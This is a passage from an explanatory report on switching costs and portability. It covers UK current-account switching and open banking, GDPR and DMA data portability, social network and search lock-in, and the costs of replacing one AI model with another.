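These rates slightly overstate personal switching, because about 3% of the switches are by small businesses and charities. The Independent points out that they also leave out people who move their money without using the service. The CMA cites a survey in which about 6% of personal customers switched in a year, compared with about 3% at the time of its 2016 retail banking inquiry. The rate among small businesses is about 3% and has hardly changed since 2002. The CMA still describes both rates as low.

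The 2016 inquiry also estimated that personal customers in Great Britain could have saved £92 a year on average by switching, and small businesses about £80, according to The Asian Banker's *CMA paves the way for open banking revolution*. It estimated that customers who were overdrawn for one or two weeks a month could have saved £180.

### Why so few people switch

The gain is probably too small for many customers to bother switching. A saving of £92 a year is less than £8 a month, and someone who expects an afternoon of paperwork may reasonably decide to stay. Switching rises when there is more to gain. It was more common in 2023 and 2024, when higher interest rates raised the return on savings.

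In its provisional findings in 2015, the CMA reported that heavy overdraft users could save the most, up to £260 a year, yet overdraft users switched even less than other customers. Small gains cannot explain this, but overdraft users had a particular reason to hesitate: a new bank might not offer them the same overdraft. The CMA later required the operator of the switch service to work with banks so that customers get a firm answer about their overdraft before they move.

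Banks' offers differed enough for the choice to matter. The CMA found that expensive accounts of below-average quality were losing customers to better ones more slowly than it would expect in a healthy market. Among people who switched between April and June 2026, 74% preferred their new account and 2% thought it worse. The most common reason for preferring the new account was better online or mobile banking, ahead of interest. People who switch presumably expect to benefit, so these figures don't show that other customers would benefit too.

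Customers who stay with a bank for years may not be satisfied with it. PYMNTS's *UK watchdog criticised for allowing bank account con trick to go on* reports that more than half of customers had been with their bank for over ten years, and more than a third for over twenty. Some were surely content, but only 16% had looked at other accounts in 2014, so most had not checked that year whether they could do better.

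Fear of mistakes seems to matter less now than it did in the past. At the time of the CMA's inquiry, customers expected switching to be complicated, slow and risky, according to Financial Reporter's *CMA: banks not under enough competitive pressure*. By mid-2026, the switch service's confidence index, which combines answers about ease, speed, security and how well the service would handle problems, stood at 92%, yet most people still stayed with their bank. Knowing about the service isn't enough to make people switch either. Awareness is highest among people over 65, at 91%, but those aged 25 to 40 made more than 130,000 of the 319,529 switches in early 2026, according to *Birmingham takes top spot in Current Account Switch Service's Regional Rankings* (2026).

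Field trials with savings accounts give the best evidence on inattention and effort. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2021) reports trials on about 124,000 customers of five British banks and building societies. Reminders and letters with a box showing the better rates customers could get had modest effects at best. A form that customers could sign and return in a prepaid envelope raised switching by about nine percentage points, but it moved them only to a better account at the same bank. Many customers who noticed the information still stayed, partly because they expected to gain little and overestimated how long moving would take.

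Bank customers also seem to make little use of published quality scores. Since the inquiry, banks have had to display how many of their customers would recommend them. Most of the 11 providers that gave figures to the CMA reported only hundreds of visits a month to the pages showing these scores. Barclays cited research in which 13% of people opening an everyday account had used the scores, while half had used price comparison websites. The CMA now proposes to drop the requirement.

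Small gains and inattention therefore explain more of today's low switching rate than fear of errors does. Some customers also start using a new bank without leaving their old one. Banks told the CMA that more people now hold accounts with several banks, so someone may do most of their spending through a new app while the old account stays open.

### Open banking

The 2016 inquiry also led to open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other companies and make payments through them. The CMA hoped this would make accounts easier to compare and would encourage new services. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the technical standards, counted more than 15 million UK users in July 2025. Typical uses include paying credit card and tax bills, topping up savings, viewing several accounts in one app and showing a lender proof of income.

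None of these requires leaving a bank, and an app that shows several accounts makes keeping an old one more convenient. Switching by personal customers has risen since 2016, but app-based banks grew over the same period, so it is hard to attribute the increase to open banking. Switching did not rise among small businesses, which could also share their data.

The United States tried to create a similar right under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised. Banks sued, and in 2025 the Bureau decided to reconsider the rule. That October a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until its review was finished.

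### How a right that few people use can help the rest

A right to switch can be useful even if few customers use it. Lyons describes a standard way to classify the benefits of number portability, which separates what customers gain by switching from what everyone gains when companies compete harder. Before introducing portability, regulators found the gains from competition difficult to estimate, so they mostly left them out or guessed. An assessment for Ireland assumed that prices would fall by 3%. Lyons later found a fall about three times as large in countries with fast transfers, even before counting the long-run effect.

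Customers who stayed also got lower prices. Lyons measured phone companies' average revenue per minute across all their customers, and it would be hard for discounts to the few who switched to lower that average so much. Viard's evidence is more direct. He found virtually the same effect in the whole sample as in only the contracts that AT&T had revised, which would mostly have served existing customers.

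But toll-free companies had to offer old and new customers the same price, whereas British banks can pay people to join without giving their existing customers anything. In October 2026, Barclays began offering some new customers a £600 bonus (Dhanjal, 2026, *Barclays launches £600 switching bonus*). That is more than six times the average annual saving that the CMA estimated in 2016. The bonus resembles the introductory discounts in Farrell and Klemperer's model.

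Banks also replace many of the customers they lose. In the first quarter of 2026, Santander lost 46,125 customers through the switch service and gained 41,402. Lloyds Bank gained 24,349 more than it lost, but Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to the same group, lost 25,386 more than they gained. Across all the brands that published figures, customers made about 313,000 moves, and nearly two-thirds of these cancelled out. Hirschman worried that exchanges like this would hide the warning a firm gets when customers leave. The warning was easier to see at Barclays, which had a net loss of 20,780, and Nationwide's net gain of 58,448 was also a clear signal.

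### What made the right to switch work

The successful schemes let customers keep what would have been hardest to lose, which was the number for phone customers and the flow of payments for bank customers. Both were fairly easy to transfer because phone companies already shared a number format and banks already shared a format for payment instructions. The prompts and style settings that a hospital builds up around an AI scribe have no such common format.

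Customers also needed switching to be quick and not to depend on their vigilance. The bank service redirects payments that people forget to update, and the savings trials suggest that even filling in a form can deter many people. Britain has since made it easier to change broadband supplier too, with a process called One Touch Switch. In its first two years, 3.5 million people used it, according to Jackson (2026, *3.5 million UK people have switched broadband via One Touch Switching*).

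British banks must give former customers up to five years of payment history, which can help them apply for a loan elsewhere. Several banks asked the CMA to end this duty because lenders now rely more on credit reference agencies. In August 2026 the CMA provisionally decided to keep it, after Britain's financial regulator warned that some customers might be afraid to switch without it.

Regulators also had to keep enforcing the right after the system was running. Pay.UK, Barclays and Lloyds asked the CMA to remove the legal commitments behind the switch service, including the 36 months of redirection, arguing that the commitments had achieved their purpose. Pay.UK said it would keep the redirection without them. The CMA provisionally decided to retain the commitments because no other rule would require the same protections if the industry later decided to drop them.

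## Why do so few people use data portability on online platforms?

People in the EU have had a legal right since 2018 to take much of their data with them from online platforms, but few seem to use the right, and many of those who do are not leaving the platform. Posts, purchases, searches and contacts are harder to move than a phone number because there is much more data and it has no standard form. Most services let users export some data, but hardly any can import what another service has exported. Experiments with social media and web search also suggest that many people would stay even if the transfer worked perfectly.

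### What the law lets people take

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to receive their personal data "in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly, but only "where technically feasible". Wong and Henderson (2019) explain in *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* that the company has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge.

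The right to data portability covers only data that the person "provided" and that the company processes automatically under a contract or with consent. Data protection authorities take this to include records of how someone used a service, but not the conclusions the company drew from them. On this reading, a music service must hand over the list of songs someone played, but not its estimate of what they would like next. The transfer must not harm other people's rights, which may limit what someone can take from a shared conversation. The authorities hoped that services would become interoperable, but the law does not require this, nor does it require a competing service to accept the data.

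The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further than the GDPR for the companies that run the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The seven gatekeepers are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Since March 2024, Article 6(9) has required the first companies designated to give users free, continuous and real-time access to their data. Users can also authorise another company to collect it for them. The European Commission gives the example of a business that, with a user's permission, retrieves their Google search history through a programming interface. Under the GDPR, the same user might get a single file that is out of date the next day.

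### What happens when someone asks

Wong and Henderson began their test on May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. They wrote a program that emailed requests to 230 organisations holding data about one of them. Within three months, 172 had completed the request, including 32 that said they held only an email address and correspondence. Half of the 172 took 19 days or less.

The replies varied widely. Many organisations sent spreadsheets, but a bank sent scans of printed tables, which a computer cannot easily read. One organisation included other people's personal data by mistake. Some confused the request with a demand to see or delete the data, and four said they had never received such a request.

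Two years later, Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability between Online Services*, asked 182 services for exports. Their sample included the most visited websites in Germany, apart from those that were unsuitable, for instance because they did not offer free registration. Only 68 services had a download button or a request form, so the researchers had to email the others. Half of the exports arrived within four days, much faster than in 2018, but most services still failed to meet all the requirements:

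| Result | Number of services | Share of the 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent some kind of export in time | 135 | 74% |
| Sent everything the user had actively provided | 101 | 55% |
| Used a suitable file format | 69 | 38% |
| Met all three requirements | 52 | 29% |

The researchers then looked for ways to load data into 190 services. None offered a direct way to import an Article 20 export. About three-quarters (146) had no import function, and only 13 could import data for all their main functions. Someone could therefore obtain a complete file in the right format and still be unable to import it into another service.

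Syrmoudis and colleagues found that popular services exported more data than less popular ones, although economic theory had suggested that they would export as little as possible to avoid helping their rivals. They attribute this to the lack of a working system for direct transfers, which meant that popular services had little to lose by exporting more. Smaller services had more to gain from importing data but did not offer better ways to do it. A small music service would probably have to write and maintain a converter for each rival's files to gain a few new customers.

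Data portability depends on whether the receiving service can import the data. More than 90% of the financial and legal services in the sample failed to comply with Article 20, mainly because of their file formats, yet this group had the largest share of services that could import data for all their main functions. Syrmoudis and colleagues think this is probably because a separate EU law requires banks to help customers switch accounts.

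Services' support for data portability did not improve much from 2020 to 2022. Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024) repeated the requests to 129 services in each of those years for *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries*. They found that 31% fully complied in 2020, 29% in 2021 and 33% in 2022, and only 16% complied in all three years. About 70% of the services they checked for import functions had none in 2020, and only three of those had added one by 2022.

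Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. As of November 2020, a public list of GDPR penalties showed no fines against online services for breaking Article 20.

### How many people use these rights

Many people have never heard of the right to data portability. *The Right to Data Portability* (Kuebler-Wachendorff, Luzsa and colleagues, 2021) found that consumers barely knew about it. *Data Portability*, an article from the Bavarian research institute bidt, reports that many people want to move data between services but know little about the law. The think tank CERRE also found little sign of people exercising the right in *Two years of GDPR* (2020).

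A 2019 survey cited by Syrmoudis and colleagues gives higher figures. Depending on the EU country, 6% to 19% of respondents said they had used the right to data portability. Some may have been thinking of the older right to see one's data, which even companies confused with portability. We also can't tell from the survey how many people took their data to a competitor.

There are still few figures on the DMA's newer portability tools. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that "thousands" of users download their data from the gatekeepers and that around 40 other companies have connected to the tools. Thousands of users is a very small number for platforms that each have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, though the Commission presents these figures as a tangible effect after two years.

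Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, gives more precise figures for Google's portability tool. Google offers the tool voluntarily in the UK, and the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) proposes to make it compulsory for search data. Companies connected to the tool had at most 1,000 UK users in February 2025, but between 200,000 and 250,000 by August. The Commission's "thousands" may understate how many users one or two popular apps can attract. Even so, 250,000 people is only about one for every 200 British adults with a current account.

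Much of this activity has little to do with leaving Google. One benefit the CMA expects is that more people will earn money from their data. The Commission's examples include Fabric, which lets people share their history with other apps and AI agents to give them more context about the user.

Many people also give up partway through. One startup offered 932 people a reward for sharing their Google data. 822 of them chose to continue, but only 238 completed Google's consent screens. In a smaller trial by the same company, 189 of 233 people continued and 47 finished. The startup suspected that an orange warning message and a series of checkboxes put people off. Another company lost only about 30% of people at this stage, so some of those who dropped out of the startup's trials may have had doubts about the startup itself. The CMA considers some friction reasonable when people are about to hand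 over personal data, and it has not proposed changing the screens.

### Leaving a social network alone

A user who leaves a social network can export years of posts, but the people who read them stay on the old network. Data portability therefore leaves the largest obstacle to switching in place. Phone customers do not have this problem because phone companies connect calls to each other's networks, so a customer who moves from AT&T to Verizon can still call everyone they know. For many phone customers, having to change numbers was the last large obstacle to switching, and number portability removed it.

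Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues measured this obstacle in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept their accounts. They also asked what the students would pay, or need to be paid, if the others deactivated too. Real money was at stake, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. The averages were:

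| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The average TikTok user would have needed to be paid $59 to leave the platform while others stayed, but would have given up $28 to be rid of it if everyone else left too. Asking only the first question would have made TikTok seem to be worth $59 to that user. The $87 difference between the two values, $59 and −$28, depends entirely on what other people do. By this measure, about 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

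Unlike the people in the earlier messaging example, who would all gain by moving to a better service, many of the students preferred having no service to having the one they used. They kept using it partly because they feared missing out. When most students are on TikTok, those who are not on it feel excluded, and a file of their old videos would not change that.

The results apply to students over four weeks, and older users may care less about what their peers do. Many of the students valued the platforms, so closing them would have made some people worse off. Still, the experiment is good evidence that someone can dislike a service and be free to leave it, yet have sensible reasons to stay.

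### From Twitter to Mastodon

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 gave many users a reason to leave at the same time. Some went to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose users can follow and message one another. In *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), Jiahui He, Haris Bin Zia and colleagues identified 136,009 people who had opened accounts there and tracked what they did on both networks.

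Only 2.26% of the users who moved from Twitter to Mastodon had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts. Many of the others used both platforms, often to discuss different subjects. On average, about 6% of the people a migrant followed on Twitter had also moved, or about 12 out of 200.

The 2.26% figure probably understates how many people left, since some stop using an account without deleting it. The researchers identified migrants by the Mastodon addresses these users had posted on Twitter, so they missed anyone who moved without posting one. They also looked only at the first weeks of the migration, when people had good reason to keep both accounts while they waited to see where others would go.

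Using both networks makes a move less risky, because nobody has to lose all their contacts at once. It also gives the supplier less warning that users are leaving. A company that counts accounts would have seen almost no loss from these migrants, though one that counts posts or time spent might have noticed a loss.

### Opening WhatsApp to other apps

Interoperability deals with this obstacle more directly, because it lets people change apps and still reach those who stay. Article 7 of the DMA requires gatekeepers with large messaging services to connect with any rival that asks. The duty currently applies only to Meta, for WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. It first covered messages between two people, now includes group chats, and will extend to voice and video calls in September 2027.

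Two small companies, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched apps that work with WhatsApp in November 2025. BirdyChat connects messaging to office tools, while Haiket specialises in voice messages with simultaneous transcription. In its compliance report the following March, Meta (2026) listed BirdyChat as fully launched and Haiket as still in advanced beta testing. The European Commission says several existing messaging services have shown interest but have not connected. It takes the two launches as proof of demand, although it considers it too early to judge the effect. The launches show that some companies want to connect to WhatsApp, but they don't show whether many users want this.

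WhatsApp users must also choose to allow these chats, according to Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025). In the earlier example of 51 people on a messaging service, someone could gain by moving alone if they could still message all 50 contacts. But if only five contacts had turned the feature on, the new service would give that person a value of 35, compared with 60 for staying. Moving alone becomes worthwhile only once 31 of the 50 have opted in, and they have little reason to do so before they know someone who has left.

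The Commission also considered extending the duty to social networks. A study it commissioned found that this was technically feasible, with varying difficulty, but a survey in all 27 member states found mixed demand. People were more interested in adding outside services, such as a different content filter, to their existing network than in contacting users of other networks. The Commission decided that an extension would be premature.

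### When there is nothing to move

Web search is a useful comparison because people can change search engines without exporting data or needing anyone else to move. If data and contacts were all that kept people on a platform, Google's users would switch easily.

Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop computer users to distinguish between three possible reasons why people do not switch search engines (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2025).

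The nuisance of changing the setting explained very little of why people stayed with Google in one experiment. When researchers required one group of Google users to choose a search engine, the share using Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

Others might underrate a rival they have hardly used. The researchers offered to pay a group of Google users to try Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted came to think better of it, and 33% preferred to keep using it after the payments ended. These people may have been more open to Bing than those who refused the money, but the result shows that people cannot learn what a product is like to use from a choice screen.

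Finally, people may not think about their search engine. When the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many users did not change it back. Few people had picked Bing when they made an active choice, so this looks more like inattention than a considered preference.

The researchers estimated that Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs and faced no obstacles to choosing. Each user would gain about $6 a year. Google would still keep most of its users, many of whom prefer it. The small gain helps explain why people don't look for alternatives, as with British bank accounts.

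Choice screens have done more for small web browsers. Since the DMA required Apple and Google to offer them, the browser company Aloha has reported a 250% rise in new users, and the number of daily Firefox users on iPhones has doubled in Germany and France. These results do not contradict the search experiment, because a small browser can double its users without much effect on the market leader.

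### A badly designed right or the wrong remedy?

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Portability Revisited* that few people use data portability because of how it is designed. European law, they say, still mainly serves the companies holding the data, because people can only ask for copies to move from one company's store to another's. They want people to keep their data in a secure space of their own and let apps access it there. This would help where services lack import functions, since a new service could read the data in that space instead of a rival's export file.

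There is good evidence that design affects whether people act. After Apple simplified the steps for installing a rival app store, one developer reported that the share of people who gave up fell from 65% to 25%. The DMA also requires gatekeepers to ask users before combining their data from different services. At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse, and in some cases up to 90% do. So people will make choices about their data when asked, even if few look for a way to export it.

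Software may also make exported files more useful. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) that an export can contain gigabytes of data that ordinary people cannot interpret. They had 15 participants give their exports to AI agents, which tried to pick out each person's later Amazon purchases from a list. With Amazon data alone, at least one real purchase appeared in the agent's top five picks 86.6% of the time. Adding Google data raised this to 90%. The gain is modest and the test did not involve switching services, but the agents could read different companies' files without a common format. That removes one reason small services have not built import functions.

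The opposing view is that data portability mostly addresses the wrong obstacle to switching. Better data exports would not have brought a Twitter user's friends to Mastodon, and Google's users could already try Bing without exporting any data. A right to portability could even strengthen large platforms. Syrmoudis and colleagues cite Lam and Liu's argument that people may share more data with their current provider if they expect to be able to take it elsewhere, and that the provider can then offer a better service than its rivals.

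The second case is stronger for social networks and search, where the best experiments directly measured obstacles that moving data cannot remove. It is weaker for services that people use mostly alone and that improve as they learn about the user, such as music and fitness apps. People who leave those services lose the benefit of their history if no rival can load it, and poor design is probably a large part of why few people use portability there. Chatbot histories raise a similar issue, and some people have already asked the Commission to extend portability to them.

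Smartphones should soon provide a better test of whether bad design explains why so few people use data portability. Apple and Google are building a tool that moves messages, photos, passwords and app data between iPhones and Android phones, and they released a trial version in December 2025. Unlike most Article 20 exports, the tool sends data to a company that is ready to receive it, and people who switch phones can still call everyone they know. If the tool works well but switching barely increases, it will be much harder to blame bad design.

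## How hard is it for a company to replace one AI model with another?

A company can usually replace the AI model behind its software without waiting for others to switch too, unlike a person leaving a social network. Connecting the software to a new model may only require changing settings. Most of the work is adjusting what the company built around the old model and checking that the new one performs as well as the old one. In 2025, customers moved quickly to new models, often from the same supplier, but many kept paying for models that cost far more than competitors with similar test scores.

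### What has to change

A company switching models may first have to change how its software connects to the model, because providers' APIs differ in format. A gateway removes most of this work by offering many models through a single API. OpenRouter, the leading gateway, covers hundreds of models and lets customers name a backup in case their first choice fails. It charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

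Many companies also copy OpenAI's API format, so customers can often move without a gateway. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 companies that host open-weight models. On average, about 12 of them offered a given model in OpenAI's format, but fewer than four offered it in Anthropic's. Some hosts labelled failed requests as successful, which can break software that relies on error messages. Li and colleagues work for a company that sells a routing service, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ.

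A gateway passes prompts to a new model without adapting them. Instructions that make one model write short, complete notes may make another leave things out, so someone has to rewrite them and test the results. No standard can supply those tests, because they depend on what the company needs. But the company can reuse them the next time it changes models, so the first replacement is likely to be the most expensive.

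A company that fine-tunes a closed model cannot take the fine-tuned version to another provider. It can train a new model on the same examples if it has kept them, but it has to pay for the training and testing again.

Systems that search a company's documents often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings from different models are generally incompatible, so a company that changes its embedding model has to process every stored document again. It can avoid this by keeping the embedding model and replacing only the model that writes the answers.

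A company has more to rebuild when it replaces the model behind an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets different models use the same tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent standard lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. These standards cover the connections, but the company still has to check that the new model picks the right tool and handles failed steps.

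A company that replaces an agent must also decide what the new one may read, change or buy. Marro and Torr (2026) note in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that websites have no standard way to state which actions an agent may take. The OECD warns in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) that security concerns could raise switching costs as agents gain deeper access to companies' systems, and could push customers towards bundles from large suppliers.

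The remaining obstacles involve people and contracts, which technical standards barely affect. Staff learn how to get good results from one product and may lose practice at working without it, as Narayanan and Kapur point out in *Up the Stack*. Companies may also have signed multi-year contracts, promised to spend a minimum amount or paid for credit in advance.

### What the usage data show

Demirer and colleagues studied usage on OpenRouter in 2025 and records of companies that used AI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and another at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

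The most popular models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The top ten in December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had yet been released in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. Customers also had many acceptable models to choose from. About 90% of usage went to models that scored 0.6 or less on a combined index of test results, while the best scored more than 0.7.

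A popular new model does not necessarily take customers from rival companies. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, but use of rival companies' models showed no obvious change (Fradkin, 2025, *Demand for LLMs*). Azure's customers also moved quickly from older OpenAI models to GPT-4o in 2024.

Rivals may have lost some customers without their total usage falling. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025, so new customers could easily have replaced those who left. In a market growing this fast, a supplier that is losing customers may see only slower growth, a much weaker warning than the fall in revenue that Hirschman had in mind.

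On Azure, slightly more than half of companies used only one model in a given month by mid-2025, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several still did more than 90% of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these companies were mainly trying out alternatives.

The Azure figures are weak evidence of how much companies depend on one supplier, because nearly all the widely used models there came from OpenAI. A company that used two OpenAI models on Azure would count as using more than one model, while a company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would count as using only one.

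Fradkin found more variety in popular apps. People using the coding tools Cline and Roo Code chose a mix of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The tools therefore made it practical to use rival suppliers, though the data cover each app as a whole and can't show whether individual users chose more than one supplier.

Customers show signs of inertia even when the old and new products are nearly identical. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer can change host without changing model. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply that a host that raises its price by 10% loses only about 10% of its usage in the short run, which leaves its revenue almost unchanged. Part of that loss may come from OpenRouter's software automatically choosing cheaper hosts, so customers may react even less than this figure suggests. Some customers probably stay for speed or reliability, and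 more may leave over several months than these day-to-day comparisons can show.

### Lock-in or better quality?

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. In a later version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate a difference of about 90%. But open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025.

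Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to estimate how much customers could save by switching. For each closed model used on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that was both cheaper and better on a standard test. One such model, Alibaba's Qwen 235B, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

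By one estimate, moving customers to better, cheaper open-weight models would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 71%. The same cut across the market for AI models sold through APIs, estimated at $35.1 billion, would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. Other assumptions give savings of between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

These totals are rough. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, and its customers may be unusually willing to try different models. The market estimate comes from a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so benefits if the market looks large. Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Most importantly, the calculation leaves out the cost of switching and assumes that test scores measure everything customers care about.

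Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have good reasons to pay more for closed models. These models may make fewer mistakes in real work, or their providers may be easier to hold responsible for failures. The cost of switching may deter other customers, or they may not know that a cheaper model exists. The data cannot separate these explanations. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

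Some customers keep using an old model after the same company releases a better one at a similar price. Many stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet appeared, for instance. They can't have been avoiding an unfamiliar supplier or a new contract, but they may have preferred the way the older model worked, wanted to avoid testing a new one, or not paid attention to the release. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that trying out models may be harder than it appears, even on OpenRouter, where switching between them is simple.

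Expensive models also do well when much of the usage is new, and customers with nothing invested in a model aren't locked in to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most popular models on OpenRouter in early 2025, while the platform's traffic was growing fivefold. It cost $3 per million tokens of input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding test, 72.9% to Claude's 60.4%. Some of the growth came from existing customers, but many newcomers probably chose Claude because they thought it was better or had heard good things about it.

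Quality and reputation therefore probably explain more of the closed models' lead on OpenRouter than the difficulty of switching does. The same may not be true of banks, hospitals and other large organisations that have built complicated systems around one model. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and tend to be young companies, so its data provide little evidence about the organisations with the most to rebuild.

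### Moving in the middle of a conversation

Long conversations can make switching look extremely expensive. Each time a user sends a message, the model has to take the whole conversation into account. Providers save computing by keeping a processed copy of the earlier text, called a cache, and they charge much less for reusing it. DeepSeek, for example, charges about 2% of its normal input price for cached text on one of its models. A rival provider doesn't have this cache, so it has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

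Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured the difference by sending identical conversations to DeepSeek, which had them cached, and to Qwen, which did not. At 100,000 tokens, the request to Qwen cost 2,412% more, or about 25 times as much. But when DeepSeek also had to process the text from the beginning, Qwen was 44% cheaper:

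| Length of conversation | Qwen compared with DeepSeek's cached price | Qwen compared with DeepSeek's uncached price |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% more | 46.8% less |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% more | 44.3% less |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% more | 44.2% less |

The large premium therefore comes from losing DeepSeek's discount. At Qwen's list price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, processing a conversation of this length costs only one or two US cents. A company can avoid even that cost by letting existing conversations finish on the old model and starting new ones on the new model.

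The cache discount matters more to a company that sends each message to whichever model is cheapest at the time, because it may lose the discount whenever it changes models. The same can happen when a company changes models during a long task by an AI agent. Caching may therefore discourage companies from alternating between suppliers more than it discourages them from leaving one for good.

Speed can be a more noticeable obstacle than price. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen took about 71 seconds to begin answering without a cache, while DeepSeek took 1.5 seconds with one. Qwen still took 41 seconds with a cache, so most of the delay came from the service itself. Lu and colleagues tested only these two services, and the figures could be very different for others.

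One proposal is for providers to charge less for older parts of a conversation, even when the conversation began with a rival. The new provider would need a reliable record of how old each part was. No provider currently offers such a discount.

### When does a replacement pay for itself?

Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on an AI model. A rival would do the same work for 40% less, but moving would cost $300,000 in staff time, testing and other expenses. The company would save $20,000 a month, so it would take 15 months to recover the cost. These figures are only an illustration, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

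| Monthly spending | Rival's discount | Cost of moving | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 40% | $300,000 | 15 months |
| $50,000 | 90% | $300,000 | 6.7 months |
| $500,000 | 40% | $300,000 | 1.5 months |
| $50,000 | 40% | $60,000 | 3 months |

How hard it is to switch models depends more on how complicated a company's systems are than on how many requests it sends. A company that uses one simple application heavily can switch more easily than a small organisation with a complicated one. Good tests and a gateway can make it much easier for the same organisation to switch, as the last row suggests.

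Fifteen months is a long time in a market where a model often leads for only a few months, so the company might benefit from waiting for a better offer.

Falling prices can also make switching less worthwhile. The OECD estimates that the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 6% a month. If both suppliers' prices fell at that rate and the company's usage stayed the same, its monthly saving would shrink too, and it would take about 34 months to recover the $300,000. But agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so many companies' bills may rise even as prices fall, which would make switching pay off sooner.

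A company that wants to switch because its model has become less safe may not save anything on its bill. It then has to decide whether avoiding the risk is worth $300,000. If other people would bear most of the harm, the company may have little financial reason to pay.

### Lock-in above the model

Narayanan and Kapur agree that replacing the model itself is easy. They expect competition to push the price of using a model down towards what it costs to run. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to sell products that are harder to replace, as makers of business software have done for decades.

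An AI company can make its product harder to replace by storing a customer's documents, past conversations, custom instructions and working procedures. A rival with an equally good model could still perform worse because it lacks this information. Narayanan and Kapur think the strongest lock-in could come from "digital workers", agents that work alongside many teams and learn how an organisation operates. Anthropic launched an early example, Claude Tag, in June 2026. Such an agent becomes an employee that "effectively cannot be fired" unless customers can take its knowledge elsewhere.

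Software companies can also include AI in products the customer already pays for. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365, and Google can add Gemini to Workspace, much as Epic has added an AI scribe to its medical records software. The AI then seems to cost nothing extra, so a separate AI company finds it hard to compete on price.

This is mostly a forecast based on the history of business software, and Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge several reasons it might be wrong. Large customers can demand portability before they sign. Much of the most useful data is in systems run by other companies, such as Salesforce and SAP. Open standards could make agents easier to replace. AI companies' efforts to build marketplaces around their products have also had little success so far.

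### Agents that do the moving

Marro and Torr argue that AI agents will make lock-in much weaker. Companies often put up with incompatible systems because programmers would need weeks to connect them. An agent can work out which fields in one system match those in another, convert the data and write the connecting code. If a supplier offers no export function, an agent can open the website and copy the information as a person would. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

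If Marro and Torr are right, a supplier gains less by making its product incompatible with others. An agent could also rewrite a company's prompts for a new model and run its tests overnight. This would eliminate much of the programming cost included in the example's $300,000.

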